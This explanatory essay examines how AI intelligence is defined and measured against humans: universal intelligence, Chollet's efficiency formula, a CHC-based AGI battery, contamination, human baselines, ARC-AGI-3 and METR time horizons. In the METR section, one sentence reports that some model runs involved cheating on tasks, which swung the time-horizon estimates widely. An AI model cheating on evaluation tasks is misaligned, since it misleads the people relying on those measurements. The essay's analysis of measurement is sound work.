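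The same trick works against any particular agent, since an environment can always be designed so that the agent's first action leads to a permanent loss of reward. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, can therefore score close to zero under some choices of language. Any strategy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

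These languages are contrived, and the proof does not show that two ordinary ones would disagree about a person and a chess program, for example. Allowing only languages that translate easily into some standard language might exclude the contrived ones, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by favouring languages that others can easily simulate, but found that the equations he needed to solve have no solution. So far nobody has found a mathematical reason to prefer one language over the others.

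### Attempts to build a test

Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could calculate Υ, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Finding a program that generates the environment gives only an upper limit on its complexity.

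The C-test, published by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, avoids the problem by using a different measure of complexity that also counts running time. Its questions resemble those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People who took the test got plausible results. But Legg and Veness report that measuring the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. Test-takers also only continue sequences, so they never have to explore or plan. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses language models as its reference.

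Legg and Veness tried to approximate universal intelligence more directly. They generated environments by writing random programs in a tiny language with eight symbols, discarded those that ran for too long, and averaged each agent's rewards over the rest. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that acted at random, which scored zero, to an approximation of AIXI. Small changes to the language did not alter the results much. Legg and Veness acknowledged that this was only one data point, since they had tried only one reference machine. They did not test any people.

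Insa Cabrera tested people as part of a Spanish project to build an intelligence test for any kind of agent. The test-taker moved around a small set of connected cells while rewards and punishments moved in a pattern. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Veness suspect the environments had the kind of random structure that suits algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype test "does not measure intelligence properly".

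That conclusion may well be right, but it shows how hard it is to measure intelligence without relying on human scores. The project was meant to measure people and machines on a neutral scale, but when people did not outscore the machines, the result counted as evidence against the scale. If designers keep revising a test until people beat simple programs, the test cannot provide independent evidence that people are more intelligent than those programs.

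### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, raised a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that performance alone is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but we can't infer the same about a program whose developers wrote the chess knowledge into it. The paper also introduced ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles for people and machines.

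In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had learnt to play Atari video games through trial and error on simplified versions of the same games. The agents' scores fell sharply, while people coped with the changes. The agents had evidently learnt something narrower than how to play the games.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, his formula is:

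intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the share of the information needed to solve the task that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a solution that fits the training examples needs more changes to work in the test. For instance, a learner that has seen −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true" might adopt the simple rule "positive numbers are true" and fail on −0.1 if that number is labelled "true".

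Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for both, and that skill and value are set to 1. Both have priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second 0.6/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.67, whereas a measure of skill alone would rank them equal.

Legg and Hutter had already considered efficiency as a criterion for intelligence and mostly rejected it. They argued that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses, and that a rat that could think as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They were willing to call even a huge table of ready-made answers intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Chollet's formula would give such a table a score close to zero, because its developers had already supplied the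 answers and left it no need to generalise. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a position in between. It doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Applying Chollet's formula to a person requires numbers that nobody has. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that one kind of game-playing AI may need about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, whereas most people work out a new game in under 10 hours. Finishing a game is not quite the same as working it out, and a 20-year-old player also brings more than 100,000 waking hours of experience with objects, obstacles and other people, perhaps including many hours of other games. The formula counts only the experience that helps with the new game, and nobody knows how much of it does. Classing that experience as prior knowledge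 does not remove the problem, because the formula has both prior knowledge and experience in its denominator.

People also have innate knowledge. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that infants start with basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and space. He admits that psychologists have not established the exact list. His formula also uses the same uncomputable kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so it cannot be calculated exactly for a machine either. In practice, he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on new tasks and with limited practice. This approach assumes that the priors match instead of measuring them.

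### Intelligence and achievement

Psychologists make a related distinction between intelligence and achievement. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal through perception and thought. Their definition for machines is the same, except that computational algorithms replace perception and thought. Success on problems that a person or system has studied or practised is achievement or, at a high level, expertise. A pupil who solves a type of equation after a term of lessons shows achievement, while one who works it out without having seen anything like it shows intelligence.

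Gignac and Szodorai criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for not requiring goals to be new, and Chollet's for making learning the core of intelligence when it is only one of many abilities. On the evidence available in 2024, they thought AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps some expertise, much more clearly than intelligence.

It is hard to decide what counts as new. Ideally, they say, the test-taker should not even know what type of question to expect. Yet they count vocabulary tests as valid intelligence tests, and people can define "ambiguous" only if they have encountered the word before. Novelty also depends on the test-taker, so the same puzzle can measure intelligence in one person and achievement in another who has practised. To classify a machine's success as intelligence or achievement, one has to know what was in its training data.

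### Which tasks count, and how much

Under all three definitions, skill at one practised task does not establish intelligence. Anyone claiming that a machine and a human are equally intelligent therefore has to compare them on a range of tasks and, on Chollet's view, also state what each knew beforehand. None of the definitions determines which tasks to include. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurements and scales researchers choose.

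Chollet accepts this. He calls the value of one range of tasks over another entirely subjective and rejects the search for a universal scale. People are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four, so a test full of four-dimensional puzzles would make them look unintelligent. He chooses tasks that matter to people, so his definition still depends on human interests even though it doesn't use human scores. Other choices would give odd results. If only mazes counted, for example, people and mice would be about equally intelligent. Guimaraes, Zheng and Perona (2025) had people play a virtual version of a maze from an earlier study of mice, and the two species performed similarly.

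The weights given to the tasks matter as much as the choice of tasks. Suppose a person scores 0.9 on practical tasks and 0.3 on mathematics, and a machine scores 0.4 and 0.95. If the two kinds of task count equally, the machine leads by 0.675 to 0.6. If practical tasks make up 70% of the total, the person leads by 0.72 to 0.565. Their totals are equal when practical tasks make up about 57%.

Comparing two agents would not require weighting the tasks if one did at least as well as the other on every task and better on some. This can easily happen on a short list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that it never happens across all the environments a computer could simulate, because whenever one agent earns more reward than another in one environment, another environment rewards the second agent and punishes the first.

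## What happens when AI systems take human tests

Psychologists have been choosing tasks to test people for more than a century, and AI researchers have started to borrow their choices. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test battery for machines built around the broad abilities of CHC theory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

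### Ten abilities at ten points each

Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to a rule that changes without warning. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0 on this ability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 7, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

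| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for storing memories come from tasks such as recalling a conversation from the day before. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who also co-authored the battery, and Hiscott (2025) explain that a model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it starts every session from the same state. Users can get around this by pasting earlier conversations into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and do not count it as long-term memory.

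That rule is defensible, since nobody may bring a diary to a memory test. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. A system that saves notes and looks them up later might then earn some of the missing points. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

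Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's score depends heavily on the weights. It would be 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, but 48.5% if those three counted for only 5% each.

The division into ten abilities is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the broad abilities in an earlier account of CHC theory by Kevin McGrew, another co-author of the battery. That account treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. Merging them in the AI battery would leave nine abilities and raise GPT-5's total to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that although CHC theory has an independent origin, whoever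 adapts it for machines still chooses the weights, the memory conditions and how to combine the scores.

GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of points it earned on a checklist. It does not mean that GPT-5 did better than 57% of people or has 57% of a person's intelligence. Full marks represent someone who has mastered every skill on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from merely having a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of 100%. The battery describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Graders can use whatever tests they think best, so two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

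These results are now dated. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 scores. Newer models had come out every few months. On Epoch AI's single index of AI capability, GPT-4 scores 126, and the leading model's score rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026. The index does not show how a 2026 model would score on the ten abilities, including whether it would still get zero for storing memories.

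### Penalising uneven profiles

In a total score, strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall but zero on storing memories, and so be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They therefore advise reporting the whole profile of scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the total instead, using a family of averages:

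M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score on each ability, and p controls how much a high score can offset a low one. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, it is the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another gets 50, 30 and 18 respectively, while a system that scores 50 on both gets 50 every time. Fourati's final score, the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

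The idea is sensible, but the results depend heavily on the treatment of zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A minimum of 1% of full marks would give 39%. The battery awards only whole points, so it cannot distinguish a memory score of one millionth from one of 1%.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's grid puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because there is no reason why percentages on two different tests should match.

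### The same test in words and pictures

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which figure is missing from a three-by-three grid. In a search task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker must work out a sorting rule, which then changes without warning.

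The models did better on text versions of the tests than on image versions, and the best models matched or beat the human volunteers on all three text versions. Khoja and Hiscott report a similar effect from a visual IQ test, on which the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received descriptions of the puzzles instead of the images. People did better on the picture version of the matrices. They averaged 81% on it in an earlier study, while nine volunteers averaged only 43% to 44% on a version made of letters and symbols, though that sample was small and the two versions contained different puzzles. Whether a model beats people at matrices can therefore depend on how the tester presents them.

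Adapting a test for machines can also change what it measures. In the search task, Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models a full record of their earlier moves, because the models would otherwise have had no information about them. The task was designed to test memory, but the record made remembering unnecessary. Eleven volunteers scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with it, so forgetting accounted for most of their errors. GPT-5 had the record but scored only 0.63 in one image condition, compared with 0.99 when text accompanied the image. The researchers conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, but trouble reading the image would explain the higher score with text equally well.

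### Contamination and wording

IQ norms assume that people have not seen the questions before. A language model's training data may include the questions and their answers, which is called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, although it would score only 60% on new questions of the same difficulty.

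Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes raise their models' scores by training on material very similar to the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions. Burnell and colleagues prefer tests that remain private. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, examined models' results on a public Mensa Norway test and an offline test. A much higher score on the public test would suggest contamination, though the offline questions might be harder. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that scores can also be wrong because the people who prepare a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) sometimes get the answers wrong.

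Even on new questions, a model's score can depend on how the question is asked. Haznitrama and colleagues generated 200 text matrices by computer and gave them to models both with eight options to choose from and with a blank to fill in. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with options and 38.5% without them, while GPT-5 scored 54% and 60.5%, so Claude led by 2 points with options but trailed by 22 without them. Sühr and colleagues note in their survey of such problems that the order of the options can also matter.

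Researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from new pictures. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. The stable ranking is useful for finding the best of several similar models, but less useful for judging a claim of parity, which compares a model's actual score with a human one.

### A general factor in AI models

A general factor also appears in AI models' test scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models, the number left after they removed near-copies from 3,862 models on a public website. They used 12 tests, which they matched to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.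 Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

Krakauer used fewer models but followed them over time, collecting scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those results, well above the 40 to 60% usually found in people.

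This does not show that models have a stronger general ability than people do. Psychologists normally compare people of the same age. If they pooled children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic and even with height, because all three increase with age. Krakauer's sample has the same problem, since later models are better at nearly everything.

Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark. If it accounted for 60% on all five and the remaining differences were unrelated, any two benchmarks would correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6, and the first component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68% of the variance. Release date would then produce a strong general factor without any common ability. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from the real scores, the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over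 time explains only part of the factor.

Shared training data could explain some of the remaining correlation between benchmarks. A developer who collects more text from the web gets more history, program code and worked mathematics at once. The model may then improve on benchmarks in all three subjects even if nothing it learns from the history helps it with the code. This resembles Thomson's explanation of human g, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of processes. Models released at the same time also differ in size and training compute, and removing the time trend does not remove those differences.

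The models are also not independent of one another, whereas people in a norm sample roughly are. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the thousands of models on public leaderboards derive from a very small number of originals. Ilić and Gignac removed the most obvious copies, but their 591 models with different names may still contain far fewer independent cases.

Other studies differ on whether one factor is enough. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor across 156 models, but Burnell, Hao and colleagues needed three factors to describe how 29 models performed on 27 tasks (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023).

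Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the last four. Those last four date from the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

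The 64% is very weak evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, which removed any real link between the benchmarks, the first component still explained 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. The older benchmarks had also become too easy for the best models, and when most models score above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise.

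A better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models from each of the two earlier periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer regards this as real specialisation because models within each period were released too close together for improvement over time to matter. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so steady improvement had more time to raise the correlations in the first. Specialisation is plausible, but these data cannot establish it.

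Correlations across finished models cannot distinguish a shared ability from a shared training history. AI researchers could settle the question with experiments that psychologists cannot run. They can train two copies of a model on the same data, add more program code to one copy's training data, and test whether that copy also improves at mathematics.

### Whether a question measures the same thing in a model

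Even if models had a common ability, human tests might not measure it. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. They argue that psychologists choose and score test questions according to how a particular human population answers them. For any other population, researchers have to show that the questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way, which is called measurement invariance.

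Sühr and colleagues use the example of a personality questionnaire item meant to measure open-mindedness. People rate how far they agree with the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things." The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times and compared the item's loadings with those from a sample of 470 people.

| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
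|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's, calculated by squaring the loading on that trait. In GPT-4, no loading reaches 0.3, the level at which the researchers count an item as measuring a trait. The researchers had to leave out another 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

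Sühr and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this example when they call it disputable to treat one model as a population. The human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loadings describe random variation in one model's answers. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the results might not show the usual five traits either. The conclusion is more convincing because the researchers report that they also found no invariance in earlier experiments, in which they told models to answer as different characters.

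Comparing average scores cannot replace this kind of check. About half the items on such a questionnaire are reversed, so that agreement lowers the score. A program that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of about 3. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would look much like a typical person without having read the questions.

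Ability tests, unlike personality tests, have questions with right answers, but the matrix results suggest that invariance can fail for them too. People did worse on the letter puzzles than on the picture puzzles, while models did better. The makers of a test that mixed the two kinds could therefore raise or lower models' scores relative to people's by changing the proportions. Sühr and colleagues find a similar problem in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law would raise a model's average far more than extra training in chemistry, but that would not mean that only the law training had made a model more intelligent.

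They conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests based on the ways in which models actually differ. Khoja and Hiscott's use of the CHC battery suggests a reason to keep using human tests. They use the battery diagnostically, to find the areas where a model loses points and ask what would fix each one. A model's failure to recall an address from the previous day shows a limit on what it can do, whether or not it has a human kind of memory. Human tests are a good source of such tasks because they cover abilities that developers might not think to check.

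The reply works for individual failures, but less well for the profile as a whole. Scores of 9 for knowledge and 4 for vision show an uneven profile only if a point means about the same in both areas, and the scoring does not ensure this. Burnell and colleagues propose expressing each score as the percentage of people that the system outperforms, with people and machines doing the same tasks under the same instructions and with the same tools. A model at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning would then be uneven relative to people. Their proposal, published in March 2026, used three imaginary systems as illustrations. Good tests of several abilities, including attention, learning and social understanding, still had to be built.

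## Which humans "human level" refers to

Burnell and colleagues' percentiles would compare a machine with a sample of people, so the result would depend on who was in the sample. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software that helps AI models play visual games, takes its human scores from three groups: 486 members of the public for one set of games, 106 people recruited online for another, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree for a set of picture questions. Researchers call these reference scores human baselines.

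*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that Kevin Wei, one of its co-authors, and colleagues found in a 2025 review of human baselines in AI research: small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. The last two can make a model seem to beat people when it has only matched them. Suppose 16 graduates average 92% on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of graduates like them is 92 ± 2.13 × 10/√16, or about 87 to 97%, so a model that scores 95% has not clearly beaten them.

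The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what AI developers should report about a human baseline, including how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications the participants had and what resources the participants could use. Readers can then tell which people the baseline represents, though reporting these details doesn't make it representative.

### Ordinary people on ARC-AGI

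ARC-AGI-3 has unusually well-documented human testing. It is the third version of Chollet's puzzles and consists of 135 small games without instructions, so players must find out by trial what each action does and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and tried about nine games each. They earned $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two players completed every level.

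The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person would solve far fewer. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players solved the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. The private games used to score AI systems are harder than the public ones. The selection rule can also let through games that most people would fail. If one person in five can solve a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it.

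Pay may also have affected the results. A hard game earned the same $5 as an easy one, so players could make more by abandoning hard games quickly. The designers excluded a few sessions in which people did this. Players had at least 20 minutes, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9, so some of the remaining failures may reflect impatience rather than inability.

An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each level, the basic formula is:

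score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Originally, it was the second-best player's number of actions. If the second-best player needed 10 actions, the median player 15 and an AI system 20, the system would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one.

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That score depends on the software connecting the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the alternative also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

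| Model | Standard set-up | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The second set-up is probably closer to the human test, because the players could remember their thinking from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model. Other tools would favour the machine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a third set-up in which the model could write and run code, and notes that the human players could not do this and had no scratch pad.

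With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it beats ordinary first-time players at games of this kind. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The choice between an individual and a panel also matters on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8%. Individual testers averaged about 60%, but the foundation credits its human panel with 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle. The model is therefore well above human level if that means the average tester, but slightly below it if that means the panel.

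### Estimating the whole world's scores

The people who visit a testing centre in San Francisco are not a sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues propose to use the whole world's population as the reference, with a separate difficulty scale for each ability. The level of a question is:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and B is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If B = 10 and 1 person in 100 would answer correctly, p is 10⁻² and the level is 2. If 1 in 1,000 would, the level is 3.

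A language model first rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, following written guidelines from the earlier ADeLe project. The demands include logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, five kinds of knowledge, and "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. The researchers then collect human success rates on text-only questions from five sources.

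| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged roughly 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Several samples, the largest with an average age of 25 | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly middle-aged or older | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

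No source covers the whole world, so a language model has to estimate what share of people worldwide would answer a question correctly. It is given the question, a description of the people tested and their success rate. For example, 19% of the PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his paces. The model has to estimate what share of adults could do so, including those who left school decades ago or never attended. If its estimate were 10%, the question would be at level 1 for B = 10.

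The researchers checked this step on cases with known answers. They gave five language models the success rates of a subgroup, such as women or pupils in one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. A simple alternative is to assume that the full sample had the same success rate as the subgroup.

| Test | Models' average error | Models' correlation with true rates | Error with no adjustment | Correlation with no adjustment |
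|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 7 points | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9 to 11 points | 0.76 to 0.83 | not reported | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 13 points | 0.83 |

On ICAR the models cut the error by roughly half. On TIMSS they were no better overall than the simple assumption, and they ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately. The TIMSS correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a world scale, because most people live outside the countries where the method worked best.

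Even perfect results on this check would not show that the final estimates are accurate, because each subgroup was part of the sample to be predicted, while the world includes many people unlike anyone in the five sources. Nobody knows the true world rates, and the models' estimates of them differ. On ICAR, DeepSeek V3.1's world estimates differed from the test-takers' actual rates by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34.

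Romero and colleagues deny that their method is circular. They compare it to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length, which people can then use to measure anything. This is a fair defence of the unit, but whether 1 person in 100 can solve a problem is a fact about people, and an AI model's estimate of it may be wrong. If models overestimate how well people do, every AI system measured on the scale will look less impressive than it should.

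The last step is to find B for each demand by comparing the rated levels with the estimated success rates. B was assumed to be 10 for every demand in the original guidelines, but the fitted values were about 5.1 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 32 for volume. Moving up three levels therefore divides the share of people who succeed by about 130 in knowledge but only about 4 in comprehension. The same rated level can thus place a system very differently relative to people, depending on the demand.

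Romero and colleagues conclude that, relative to people, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, and GPT-5 also did better on knowledge than on most other abilities in the CHC-based score. But they do not publish a table of the AI scores behind this conclusion. The fitted values alone cannot establish it, because volume and attention have even larger values than knowledge. Some fits are also poor. For understanding other minds, questions rated as harder came out as easier.

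The researchers also acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline. A machine could therefore reach "human level" on this scale more easily than on one based on healthy, educated adults.

### Task time as a unit

People can also serve as a reference by being timed on a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this mainly for programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

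METR usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful testers' times. If one tester takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR leaves out failed attempts, however long they took, which may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR expects its times to be too long overall, because its testers start without the background knowledge of someone already working on a project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer.

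METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon does not mean that it worked for that long or could do half of every task of that length.

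Time has a true zero, unlike IQ, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. But a model with a four-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, because the skills needed may change with task length and the horizon depends on which tasks METR chose.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

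METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, though these times are estimates (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. As models improve, the human times used for comparison are therefore increasingly estimated rather than measured.

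Models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The same model can therefore outperform a member of the public at an unfamiliar game and fall short of an experienced employee at that employee's job.

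### An exam no one person could pass

Even an expert is the wrong reference for some tests. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, contains very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools.

No one could be an expert in all the exam's fields, so a single person's score would mostly show how little of the exam that person had studied. Suppose an exam covers 100 fields equally, and a chemist answers 90% of the chemistry questions and 2% of the others correctly. She scores 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.9%. If 100 such specialists, one per field, each answered only the questions in their own field, together they would score 90%. A model that scored 74.2% would be far ahead of every specialist on the whole exam but well behind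 the group, and it might be behind each specialist in their own field.

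## How much synapses could store

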